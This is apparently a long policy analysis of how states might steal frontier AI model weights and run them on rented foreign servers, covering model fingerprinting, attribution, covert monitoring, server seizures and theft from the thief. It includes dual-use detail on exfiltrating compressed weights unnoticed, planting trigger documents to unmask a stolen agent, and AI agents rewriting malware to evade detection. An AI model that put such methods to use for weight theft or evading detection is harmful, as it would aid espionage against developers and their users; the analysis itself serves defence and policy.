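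Some properties of a matrix do not change under such rotations, including its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. If W is a matrix of weights and U and V are rotations, then U × W × V has the same singular values as W, even though its entries look different. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) build a fingerprint from the singular values and related eigenvalues of a model's attention weights, which determine how the model connects different words in a text. They report high accuracy and fewer false alarms than earlier methods, even after fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights) or quantization (storing them less precisely).

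This kind of fingerprint also makes false accusations harder. Zhang and colleagues warn that existing methods can allow people to claim a model that isn't theirs, for example by searching for an odd prompt and answer and calling them a planted trigger. Other governments might suspect the United States of this. A developer could protect itself by publishing a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of its trigger, when it releases the model. It could later reveal the trigger and let anyone check that it matched the hash. But revealing the trigger would also let every other thief train it out of its own copy.

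### When there is nothing to query

A state that steals a model for its own analysts has no reason to let outsiders use it. The developer can't type in a trigger phrase if it can't reach the model, so fingerprints in a model's answers are most useful against thieves who sell access. To identify a model on a private server, the victim state's intelligence agencies would first have to gain access to the server. They could then submit a prompt, copy some of the weights or read answers the model has already written.

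The model may leave traces elsewhere, however. If it runs hacking agents, they leave programs and commands on their victims' machines, which a developer could compare with what its own model produces in the same situation. The developer could also check its records for customer activity that matches the attack. The Chinese hacking campaign that used Claude in 2025 ran through Anthropic's own service, so the company could find the accounts and close them. If an attack looked like Claude's work but matched no customer's activity, possible explanations would include a stolen copy of Claude or a model distilled from it.

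An agent also reads whatever it finds on a network, which gives defenders an indirect way to query a private model. They could leave a document containing a trigger phrase where intruders are likely to look. If the agent then did something that only the developer's model had learned to do, such as visiting a meaningless web address, the defenders could identify it as the stolen model. No government or developer has said publicly that it does this. The method could be unreliable, and a thief could have another model screen documents first. But defenders would not need to know where the stolen model was running, so a thief faces this risk whether it runs the model at home or abroad.

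### Proving which state is responsible

A fingerprint shows where a model came from but not who is using it. If investigators found a stolen American model on a server rented by a Singapore company, that company might be acting for a state, for criminals who had bought the weights, or for a technology firm that had stolen them for its own use. Even if a state was responsible, it might have taken its copy from another thief rather than broken into the American developer.

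The prompts are probably the best evidence. A list of dissidents' phone numbers or a request to summarize a stolen defense plan narrows down the possible users, particularly if only one government is known to have the document. Payment records and login addresses also help, though a careful thief would route both through several countries. Working hours and language are weaker evidence because they are easy to fake. For example, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korean hackers, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

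Investigators might trace the front company to a country and still be unable to prove that its government was in charge. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private group's actions if the group follows the state's instructions or acts under its direction or control. Having a Chinese owner or a Russian engineer is not enough to establish that link to a state. Neither Singapore nor the United States has confirmed such a link in the Megaspeed case.

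But governments often act on evidence they don't publish. In December 2014, less than a month after hackers crippled Sony Pictures, the FBI blamed North Korea. Some outside experts found the published evidence thin. The New York Times later reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which helps explain why officials were so confident. The United States imposed sanctions without publishing that evidence. A thief state should therefore worry about what American officials privately believe, even if it is sure nobody could prove the case in court. Weak public evidence would help the thief state mostly with other governments, which might use the doubt as a reason to stay out of the dispute.

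### Too many servers to watch

An intelligence agency that searched data centers one by one for a stolen model would almost certainly fail, because there are far too many rented AI servers to inspect. A model like K3 runs on 16 B200s, so the 15,000 B200s that Tencent rents through one Japanese company could run more than 900 copies.

The victim state would do better to start with the people involved. The developer's investigation might link the theft to a known hacking unit, whose members the NSA may already be watching. Investigators might trace an attack on an embassy to a rented server. Under the November 2026 rule, many providers must identify their customers' real owners, and an agency could obtain those records legally or by hacking.

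A search of customer records could produce a short list of suspects. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10,000 customers outside the United States rent enough chips to run a frontier model, and that one of them is running a stolen model. An agency screens for new companies with unclear owners and steady use around the clock. If the screen has a 90 percent chance of flagging the thief and flags 1 percent of innocent customers, it will flag about 100 innocent customers and probably the thief. Accusing any one of them would be reckless, since the chance of being right would be less than 1 percent, but a large agency could examine them all more closely.

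The victim state's intelligence agency would have to get into each customer's server or recruit someone with access to it. Getting access would be slow, but a reliable fingerprint would then quickly show whether the server was running the stolen model. If each customer took a week and the agency worked on five at a time, searching about 100 customers would take 20 weeks. A thief that rented only for the first two months of its model's lead might be gone before the agency reached its server. A good tip would cut the search to days, so the number of servers protects a thief mainly against discovery by chance.

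### Watching without telling anyone

An agency that finds the model might decide to say nothing and keep reading the prompts. The United States could quietly warn the thief's targets, search for the insider who took the weights, and learn how well the model works for the thief. A public accusation would end all of this, and the thief would try to work out how the Americans had found the model.

The United States once discovered a large campaign of technology theft and kept the discovery secret. In 1981 French intelligence shared about 4,000 documents from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, that showed which Western technology the Soviet Union was stealing and what it still wanted. The CIA used the documents to supply the Soviets with flawed designs, according to Gus Weiss, a White House adviser who said he had proposed the plan. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983. Similarly, an AI laboratory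 that knew how a thief got in could leave a sabotaged model for the thief to steal next.

Staying silent would also let the thief keep using the model, and the United States could not warn every victim without revealing how it knew. Officials would have to justify their silence if people later learned that they had watched an attack on a hospital or an ally. The access may not last long, since the thief could close the account at any time. By Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning about secret capabilities, an agency that expects to lose its access within months has little reason to save it for a better occasion. It would probably watch for long enough to identify the users and their targets, then act.

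American officials have options between silence and a public accusation. They could have the provider close the account, citing an ordinary reason such as a failed identity check. They could also confront the thief state in private, as Barack Obama did in September 2016 when he told Vladimir Putin to stop interfering in the American election. Obama later said he had seen no further tampering with the election process, but emails that Russia had already stolen kept leaking until the vote.

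### Whether silent watching deters

A discovery that is kept secret deters nobody. The thief carries on as before while an agency watches its server, and other states have no example to learn from. If every discovery became public, six months without one would be some evidence that renting a server was safe. When agencies may be watching secretly, the same six months are much weaker evidence, but a hacking unit that wants to keep its server could easily find them reassuring.

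A thief can still fear covert surveillance even if it knows of no case like its own. Snowden's documents gave every government a detailed picture of what the NSA could do in 2013, and a competent intelligence service would assume that the NSA can do more now. Such a service may fear covert surveillance more than a police raid, because a raid would at least end the losses. The reputation of American intelligence therefore makes covert surveillance a deterrent to cautious states, but it does little to deter a state that is inexperienced or in a hurry.

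The United States has reasons both to hide its ability to find stolen models and to publicize it. The Justice Department (2024) told Senate leaders that the wider surveillance definition had been written to avoid "unnecessarily alerting foreign adversaries to sensitive collection techniques". That secrecy helps to catch a thief who has already rented a server, but it does nothing to discourage one who is still deciding. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI as the most important priority in AI security, partly because it would signal a credible commitment to defending AI. The United States could send such a signal by announcing that it had found a stolen model abroad and punishing those responsible, without revealing which server it had been watching or how it got in. One such public case would probably change other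 states' estimates of the risk more than any number of secret successes.

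## Seizure of servers and theft from the thief

An intelligence agency that finds a stolen model may choose to watch it quietly, but police could seize the machines, or the provider could cut off the customer, without knowing what the server is running. Either would end the operation, but the thief would still have its own copy of the weights and could start again elsewhere. Seizure does more damage because it also gives investigators evidence, while a provider that cuts off a customer might never look at what was on the machines.

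Someone else could also copy the weights from the thief (re-theft). The thief's server would keep working, so the thief might never find out that someone else had a copy.

### A Russian bot farm on a Dutch server

The closest public precedent for seizing a thief's server is the 2024 action against Meliorator, AI software that a Russian operation used to create fake people on social media. Its operators secretly ran it against the United States from a third country with the Russian government's support, though they had not stolen a model.

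According to the Justice Department, an editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT led the software's development. The developers hid their identities and location and began buying infrastructure in April 2022. In early 2023, with the Kremlin's approval and money, an officer of Russia's security service, the FSB, set up an organization whose members had access to the bot farm. That autumn, one of the bot farm's fake American personas replied to a political candidate on X with a video of Vladimir Putin justifying the war in Ukraine.

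The Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2024), a letter to parliament, reports that the operation used a server in the Netherlands. The server's exact location is not public, according to Techzine. On June 24, 2024, the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, disrupted the operation with the Dutch police, the FBI and the US Cyber National Mission Force. This was 26 months after the first purchases, long after a stolen model would have lost its lead over open-weight models.

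The Dutch letter does not say whether anyone seized the server. The Americans seized two internet domains that the operators had used to register fake accounts, and they searched 968 accounts. New domains cost a few dollars, so the operators mainly lost secrecy, because American court documents described the roles of the editor, the FSB officer and the Kremlin. Even that probably did Russia little harm, since its relations with both countries were already very bad. China would have more to lose from a similar case in Malaysia.

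The operators had bought the domains from a provider in the United States. The Justice Department says that the purchase broke US sanctions law and that the payments broke money laundering laws. This cheap purchase gave US investigators a legal basis to act against an operation with a server in Europe.

The Dutch agencies helped even though they saw no sign that the campaign targeted the Netherlands or the rest of Europe. They also published technical details of the software, partly because a parliamentary motion had asked the government to publicize cyberattacks more often. A thief who uses a server in such a country therefore risks publicity as well as a raid.

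### Eight hundred servers in two data centers

In 2026 the FIOD, the Dutch agency for financial crime, raided two data centers, seized 800 servers and arrested two men. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* reports that two hosting companies, WorkTitans and MIRhosting, allegedly provided servers to NoName057(16). Since 2022, this pro-Russian group has flooded European websites with traffic to knock them offline. The US Justice Department has called the group a covert project that includes employees of a Kremlin-backed organization.

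MIRhosting denies that attacks came from its network and says its customers manage their own machines. No court has convicted the company or its founder, who was one of the two men arrested.

The investigators suspect the companies of breaking EU sanctions. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned two Moldovan brothers and their hosting company, Stark Industries Solutions, for helping Russian state hackers. The brothers reportedly learned of the plan from the press about 12 days beforehand. They renamed the business and transferred its operations to WorkTitans, which kept using the same physical servers. The servers therefore ran for up to about a year after the sanctions.

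Seizing servers had not stopped NoName057(16) before. In July 2025 a police operation coordinated by Europol took down 100 servers the group had apparently rented. The Next Web infers from the later seizure that the group rebuilt quickly. Cian Heasley, a British security consultant, blames the time police need to close a rogue hosting company, which gives its customers a chance to copy everything to another one.

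A state would find a seized server full of AI chips harder to replace than the ordinary servers used to flood websites, which are cheap and available everywhere. A front company would need to find another provider with 64 linked AI chips free and pass its identity checks, soon after police had raided the previous provider. That might take weeks, using up part of the stolen model's short lead over other models.

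The FIOD was investigating the hosting companies, but customers with data on those 800 machines also lost access to it. A thief could lose its server the same way, especially if it chose a provider that asks few questions, since such providers also attract other criminals.

### Losing service in a crisis

A provider doesn't need proof of a crime to drop a customer. In May 2026, a hosting company cooperating with the Dutch police shut down more than 200 servers when it discovered that they controlled a network of 17 million hacked devices, according to Daily Security Review's *Dutch Police Seize 200+ Servers in 17-Million-Device Botnet Takedown*. Most companies would probably do the same if they learned that a customer was running a stolen American model.

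Providers also drop customers for political reasons. In July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Days later, Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. A front company running a stolen model could hardly sue to regain access to its chips without risking exposure.

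That September, Microsoft stopped an Israeli military intelligence unit from using some of its cloud storage and AI services, even though Israel was a friendly country at war. It did so because The Guardian had reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers, largely in the Netherlands. The unit reportedly moved the data out within days of the article. A state running a stolen model could likewise lose access to foreign servers, but it would keep the weights if it had its own copy.

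The effect of sanctions, by contrast, depends heavily on the provider. The EU's sanctions on Stark Industries achieved little for months because the people who ran the servers wanted to carry on. An operator that needs American chips has much more to lose. If China and the United States came close to war over Taiwan, Washington could refuse the licenses that data centers with many Chinese customers now need, the first of which fall due in February 2027. A small installation might not need a license, but a frightened operator could drop every customer whose ownership it was unsure about.

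The thief could lose its connection even if the provider kept hosting it. The American network company Lumen blocked traffic across its network to servers used by a Russian and a Pakistani spy group, without needing the hosting companies' help.

A state would probably need its model most during a crisis, to break into enemy networks and read the data it stole from them. This makes the risk of a cut-off worse than the average chance of one suggests. Suppose renting servers is worth 60 points over a year, as in the earlier invented example of the state with few chips. One crisis month accounts for 27 of those points, and each of the other 11 months accounts for 3. The chance of losing service for the month is 50 percent in the crisis and 2 percent in each ordinary month.

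The expected loss is about 14 points, almost all from the crisis month. A planner who ignored the timing and used the average chance of 6 percent per month would expect to lose 3.6 points.

A second rental in another country would protect the state against a cut-off by one nervous provider, but less well against joint sanctions by several governments. A small installation at home would be more reliable. The danger of a cut-off is therefore a good reason not to depend on foreign servers, but a weak reason not to rent them in quiet times, because a cut-off alone doesn't reveal the theft.

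### Spies who rob other spies

Fourth-party collection means breaking into another spy service's operation and taking what it has collected. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019), citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, notes that Western agencies do this too. A state that runs a stolen model abroad has to consider spies from rivals and from countries it regards as friendly, as well as the victim state.

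Hackers have acquired each other's tools in several ways. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that a group called Buckeye used American hacking tools in an attack in Hong Kong on March 31, 2016, and in Belgium an hour later. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) links the group to China. One of the tools, DoublePulsar, gives its user hidden access to a computer. It came from the Equation Group, which researchers believe is part of the NSA, and did not become public until April 2017. Buckeye's version also worked on newer versions of Windows than the public version did, so it probably came from another source.

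Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tools, but thinks the group most likely rebuilt them from network traffic recorded during an American attack. A break-in to a poorly secured American server fits the evidence less well. If Symantec is right, the Buckeye case is a weak precedent for stealing weights that were already stolen. Someone who records the traffic of a rented AI server could at best get prompts and answers, because the weights aren't sent with them.

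Itkin and Cohen (2021), in *The Story of Jian*, found that another Chinese group, APT31, had copies of the actual files of an Equation Group program more than two years before the public leak. The program exploited a then-unknown flaw in Windows. APT31 built its own version in 2014 and used it from 2015 at the latest until March 2017, when Microsoft fixed the flaw after a report from the American defense company Lockheed Martin. How APT31 got the files is not publicly known.

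Turla, a Russian group, went further and took over another state's spying operation. On October 21, 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the NSA (2019) reported that Turla had broken into the infrastructure of Iranian hackers. Turla copied files, recordings of what the Iranians typed, lists of their current victims, and the code needed to build some of their tools. It also used Iranian control panels to install its own software on victims' computers. The agencies concluded that those behind the tools were "almost certainly" unaware of this.

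Their evidence included victims whose computers had first received spyware from servers linked to Iran and later received commands from servers linked to Turla. To send those commands, Turla must have had the Iranians' encryption keys. It also scanned more than 3,500 addresses for Iranian backdoors, which suggests it did not know where they all were.

NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) recounts that the agency first described two of the tools in November 2017 as ones that Turla used. The agency did not explain publicly that they were very likely Iranian until almost two years later. Similar confusion could hurt a state that stole a model. If another thief copied the model and used it in an attack, investigators who recognized it might blame the state.

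Turla's best-documented theft from other hackers took place largely on rented servers. Microsoft calls the group Secret Blizzard, and the US government says it is part of the FSB. From late 2022, the group broke into servers used by Pakistani spies, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0156. Lumen found 33 such servers and still saw contact between the Russian and Pakistani machines in November 2024. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that the Russians put their own tools on servers holding data that the Pakistanis had stolen from Indian military and defense institutions. The Russians also used the Pakistanis' access to get into Afghanistan's foreign ministry and intelligence service.

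In April 2023 the Russians got into the Pakistani operators' workstations. Lumen inferred this partly from connections on May 4, when for almost two hours an internet address in Pakistan was both controlling one of the operators' servers and in contact with a Russian server. The organizers of the security conference LABScon describe this as the first documented case of Turla moving from another group's servers to an operator's workstation.

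Lumen thinks spies' machines are unusually easy to steal from. Commercial security software can send copies of suspicious programs to its maker, so spies who install it risk exposing their tools. They also routinely delete activity logs, which makes intruders harder to notice. A thief running a model on rented servers would face the same choice between protecting them and keeping them secret.

Microsoft says Secret Blizzard used the tools or infrastructure of at least six other groups in seven years, but it still considers the practice unusual. The thief is limited to what the first group chose to collect, and sloppy work by that group can expose both. These are only the cases that companies and governments discovered and published, so they can't be used to estimate how often spies steal from each other.

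### Copying a model takes longer than copying a tool

A hacking tool may be only a few megabytes, so a spy can copy it in seconds. Copying K3's 1.56 terabytes could take well under an hour with the provider's help, but a remote intruder would have to send the file slowly to avoid attention.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this problem for an attacker stealing weights from a developer. The copying time in days, T, is the file size divided by the attacker's transfer speed. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the attack each day, the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p)^T.

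The attacker can save time by compressing the weights past the point where the model still works, then retraining it to repair the damage. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data, it lost only 1.6 percent of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 1.52 bits per weight and given much less retraining, scored 48.5 percent on the same test, compared with roughly 70 percent for the original.

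The reported 16-fold to 100-fold compression would not apply fully to K3, which already averages about 4.5 bits per weight. At 1.15 bits, its file would shrink to about 0.4 terabytes, a quarter of its current size. The table shows the copying times and the chance of finishing unnoticed, assuming the thief has a 2 percent chance per day of spotting the intruder.

| Upload speed | Full file | Compressed file |
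| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.4 days (97%) | 9 hours (99%) |
| 10 megabits per second | 14 days (75%) | 4 days (93%) |
| 1 megabit per second | 144 days (5%) | 37 days (47%) |

The speed at which an intruder can safely upload data depends on the server's normal traffic. A server writing 10,000 tokens of text per second would send only about a third of a megabit per second, so even the slowest upload in the table would be obvious to anyone who checked. But if the model runs hacking agents that copy documents from their victims, the server will send much more data, and an intruder could hide a faster upload in it.

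A second thief who copies only part of the weights can do little with them, whereas the hacking group Buckeye got plenty of use from a handful of American tools. The second thief also needs enough AI chips to run the model, and more to retrain a compressed copy. Few criminals have that many chips, but a criminal could sell the file to a state or company that does.

A second thief also has less time to use the model. The Windows flaw that APT31 exploited stayed useful for at least two years, but a stolen model's lead lasts only months, and a second thief who takes it halfway through that period gets half the lead. The prompts and stolen documents on the server would probably be worth more to most rival spies than the weights, and they are small enough to copy in minutes.

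The first thief would still have reason to fear losing the weights, because it couldn't control how carefully the next owner hid them. If that owner sold access to the model, the developer could recognize it, investigate the original theft and perhaps find the first thief's insider. This could happen long after the first thief had closed its foreign account.

### Cheaper break-ins

AI is reducing the skill and money needed to break into a network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. As of April, no model had beaten anything harder than AISI's small, weakly defended network. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy without human help in all 12 attempts.

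GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

At the median price, trying all 10,000 foreign customers in the earlier hypothetical search would cost about $1.7 million, which an intelligence agency could easily afford. The agency would not need to know which server held the stolen model, because its agents could break into many servers and look.

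Real servers would be harder to break into than this suggests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A campaign against thousands of customers would also alert some of them. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and none in the top category, "Elite".

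AISI also turned off the model's safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. Today, the groups that can run such a model without safeguards are mainly its developer, governments working with the developer, and anyone who has stolen it. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, a model this capable could be free to download between March and June 2027. Many more groups could then attempt such break-ins.

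So far, AI has mostly helped attackers do familiar things faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, at lower cost to the attackers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A provider that installs updates and protects its passwords would stop many of these attacks, but Fireworks suffered two breaches in one month.

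As intrusion gets easier, the number of people who could copy a stolen model grows much faster than the number who could run it. This makes it more likely that criminals would steal the weights to sell them. The original thief can use the same abilities for defense by having the model look for flaws in the server it runs on and watch for intruders, but the thief would have no authority to fix the provider's own systems.

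### What a foreign location adds

Intruders could also steal the model from servers in the thief's own country. Secret Blizzard reached the workstations of Pakistani spies in Pakistan, and even the Equation Group lost its tools. As with exposure, only the risk that renting adds should count against using foreign servers.

A state has much more control over servers at home. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed to protect a running model from the most capable states. These buildings use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and restrict connections, software changes and physical access. A state could build something like this for its stolen model, or it could more cheaply put one server in a guarded room with no internet connection and have its analysts work there.

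A state that runs a stolen model on a rented server abroad can't cut the server off from outside networks, because it needs a connection to reach it, and it can't choose the guards and technicians. Confidential computing only partly makes up for this. The state also can't properly investigate a break-in there. At home it could question the staff and examine every machine, but abroad it would have to ask the provider for help and risk the provider calling the police.

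Intruders can also follow the connection back to the thief's own network. Lumen suspects that Secret Blizzard reached the workstations in Pakistan through their trusted links to the servers it had already taken over. A careful thief could manage its foreign server from separate computers kept off its internal network, though its engineers would have to follow this rule every time.

The risk a foreign server adds depends on where the state would otherwise have kept the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of re-theft is 20 percent on a rented server, 10 percent on a networked server at home and close to zero on a disk in a safe. A state that moves a running model abroad and locks up its home copy raises its risk from 10 to 20 percent. A state with too few chips to run the model at home could have left it in the safe, so renting adds almost the full 20 percentage points.

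## Which thieves would accept the risk

Whether a thief rents servers abroad depends on how badly it needs the chips, how much exposure would harm it, and who makes the decision. An intelligence agency, a company and a criminal gang with copies of the same model could decide differently.

### China's security services

A Chinese intelligence agency could run a stolen model at home on Huawei chips, so it would need foreign servers only for very large-scale work. Lohn calls China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed". Those incentives were limited until recently, but the leading models have started to give their users an advantage in hacking, and American AI companies also hold thousands of newly found software flaws worth stealing. On the other hand, Lohn thinks the two countries have different goals, with American companies trying to build the most capable AI at any cost and Chinese companies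 trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. If so, China would want a stolen model mainly for a few demanding jobs, such as finding software flaws, and could probably do those on its own chips.

Lohn also suggests that the Chinese Communist Party may fear depending on foreign technology that could be cut off in a crisis. American AI companies refuse to serve China, and China's internet controls also block their services. The United States loosened its chip controls in late 2025, but the commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. A government this wary of American hardware would probably not want its spies to run a secret program on American chips in a foreign company's building.

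Chinese secrecy rules would also discourage an agency from running a stolen model on foreign servers. The *Law on Guarding State Secrets* defines a state secret as a matter of national security or national interest that only certain people may know for a certain time (NPC Observer, 2024). A stolen American model would almost certainly qualify. The law forbids anyone to carry media containing state secrets out of the country without official approval, so a courier would need approval to take the weights abroad on a hard drive. Since a revision in 2024, people may send state secrets over the internet if they follow the official protective measures, according to Mondaq's *Message from the revisions to the Law on Guarding State Secrets*. An agency could therefore get permission to use a foreign server, but the official who approved it would take the blame if police raided the building.

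In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defense or core government affairs. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to letting foreigners use one over the internet.

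An agency that trained a stolen model on its own secret files and copied the result to a server in Malaysia would be doing roughly what the draft prohibits. The government could exempt its own spies, but the draft shows that Chinese officials already worry more about sending a model abroad than about giving people abroad access to a model in China.

Embarrassment would probably not deter the agency. Lohn describes more than twenty years of Chinese hacking of American targets, which continued despite repeated public accusations. The agency would have more to fear from losing its source inside the American laboratory or from American spies reading its prompts. Since it has chips at home, it would most likely run the model there.

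### Chinese companies

The Chinese government might give the stolen model to a company such as Alibaba or Moonshot AI. Lohn thinks China could steal AI partly to help its own industry and to weaken American companies in foreign markets. Chinese AI companies are short of chips, and several already rent thousands of them abroad. Such a company could run the stolen model on servers it already rents for ordinary work, without setting up a front company or explaining itself to a new provider.

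A company may accept a risk that its government would refuse, because the company keeps the profits while the government suffers much of the harm from exposure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that running the model abroad for a year is worth 30 points to a company. If exposed, the company would lose 50 points through blacklisting and lost business, and the government would lose another 100 through the loss of its source in the laboratory and a diplomatic crisis. With the 30.6 percent yearly chance of exposure from the earlier example, the company's expected loss is about 15 points, so it rents the foreign servers. The combined expected loss to the company and the government is about 46 points, so the government would want the company to run the model at home.

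The government could change the company's mind by threatening to punish it if the operation were exposed. In this example, the punishment would have to take at least 48 points from the company, nearly as much as everything else it stood to lose. The company would also have to believe that the government would punish one of its best AI developers.

Moonshot has already exposed sensitive Chinese data while pursuing its own interests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges to train its models. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person, collected by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military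 facilities. DeepSeek similarly forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a city's police.

These customers thought they were using a Chinese service, so the cases aren't evidence of how much risk the Chinese military or police would accept. But they show that a company seeking better training data can expose state information to an American company. Moonshot may not have known what its customer had uploaded.

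The government has legal means to restrain companies. The secrecy law binds both government agencies and businesses that have access to state secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*. Investment rules that took effect in July 2026 require companies to get authorization before exporting restricted technology. GMT8 Press' *China's New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line on AI* notes that the rules also cover indirect transfers, such as sending staff abroad or giving technical guidance. Since October 16, companies have also had to register some technology transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

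A more reliable safeguard would be to keep the weights in a government data center and let companies use the model over a network. Then no company could move the model abroad, though the government would have to supply the chips. If it gave a company the weights instead, the company would probably run them wherever it had spare capacity, which could well be in Southeast Asia.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

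Russia, Iran and North Korea have few AI chips and are already under heavy sanctions, so they would gain more from renting foreign servers than China would and have less to lose. North Korea is the extreme case. After the FBI publicly blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the United States had little left to sanction in response.

Russian spies have recently shown how much exposure they will accept. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator using Claude to spy on government and military targets in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, also known as Cozy Bear, the group whose corridor camera Dutch intelligence took over more than a decade ago. The operator targeted more than 20 organizations. When security products flagged the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection.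 Because the operator did all this through an American company's service, Anthropic could see the group's targets and custom tools.

Russia would still have something to lose, because a raid in Dubai or Kuala Lumpur would cause it trouble in a country that continues to do business with it. All three states would also lose their route into the American laboratory. They may find that route harder to replace than China would, because China has larger hacking and recruitment programs.

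These states may find it harder to rent servers than to decide whether to take the risk. American and European providers must turn them away, and the November 2026 rule requires many other data centers to look for hidden owners. North Korea has some practice at getting past such checks, since its workers have used false identities to get remote jobs at American companies. A few dozen smuggled chips at home would be enough for a small installation. But a sanctioned state that wanted hundreds of copies would probably rent if it could find a provider, so customer checks would do more to stop it than fear of exposure.

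### Middle powers

Spies from countries that host large data centers or are allied with the United States might also be tempted to steal an American model. The United Arab Emirates, Israel and France all have capable intelligence services, but there is no public evidence that any of them has tried.

These countries have less reason to steal a model because they can usually buy access, unless the developer withholds it, as with Claude Mythos in April 2026. They also have less reason to rent servers abroad, since a country with large data centers can find 64 chips on its own territory. It would have to choose the chips carefully, because an American company may own the machines.

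A middle power that stole an American model could lose the chips on which its whole AI industry depends. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States is moving toward a worldwide licensing system, in which a country may need White House approval to build critical digital infrastructure or train its own frontier models. This is a Chinese view of American policy, but it is consistent with the November rule's licenses for Malaysia, Singapore and other hosts.

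Allies sometimes take such risks. In 1985 the FBI arrested Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst who had been passing secret documents to Israel. Israel called the affair an unauthorized operation and did not officially acknowledge Pollard as its agent until 1998. Pollard spent 30 years in prison, but the alliance survived. An ally might therefore expect forgiveness for stealing a model, but it would have little reason to add to the risk by running the model in a third country.

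### Contractors and criminals

Governments also hire private companies and criminals to hack for them. The Chinese contractor i-Soon is a well-documented example, because someone posted its internal files online in February 2024. The US Justice Department charged eight of its employees in 2025 and said the company had billed Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. i-Soon hacked some targets on government orders and others on its own initiative, hoping to sell what it found.

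A contractor that stole a model on its own initiative would face the same temptation as i-Soon. It would have no cluster of AI chips, so it would need to rent one to show that the model worked, and it might do so before any official had thought about the danger. The state could then be responsible for a foreign server it had never approved.

Contractors can also be young and inexperienced. Anthropic describes a hacking group, probably based in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group used Claude to search for software flaws around the clock and targeted about fifty organizations, including foreign government agencies. Anthropic does not say that a government directed the group, but governments find their contractors in such groups.

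Criminals have shown interest in restricted models. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, and Anthropic reports that the attacker's stated goal was to reach a Claude model before its release. Every attempt failed. Other criminals steal the digital keys that give customers access to paid AI services. They can sell the keys or use them to get free computing power under the customer's name. These keys can't be used to run stolen weights, but criminals who routinely use other people's accounts are unlikely to worry much about using a rented server.

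Criminal hackers often have poor security. One member of a group that Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters, a well-known collective of data thieves, left the address of a working server and several passwords exposed. A state that relies on such hackers can deny involvement more easily, but it gives up control over how carefully they hide the model.

| Thief | Need for foreign chips | Loss if exposed | Past tolerance of exposure | Likely choice |
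| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's security services | Low, except for very large jobs | High, mainly sources and secrets | High for hacking, unknown for stolen models | Run it at home |
| Chinese companies | High | Medium for the company, high for the state | High in distillation | Rent, unless the government stops them |
| Russia, Iran, North Korea | High | Low to medium | High | Rent if a provider accepts them |
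| Middle powers | Low | Very high | Mixed | Buy access, or run it at home |
| Contractors and criminals | High | Low for them, higher for the state | High | Rent, perhaps without asking |

### Spying on American servers

The strongest evidence that the risk of exposure would not deter thieves is that Chinese groups have run secret operations on American AI companies' own servers. That risk is much greater there than on a rented machine in Malaysia, because the company that made the model can read the prompts and is looking for misuse.

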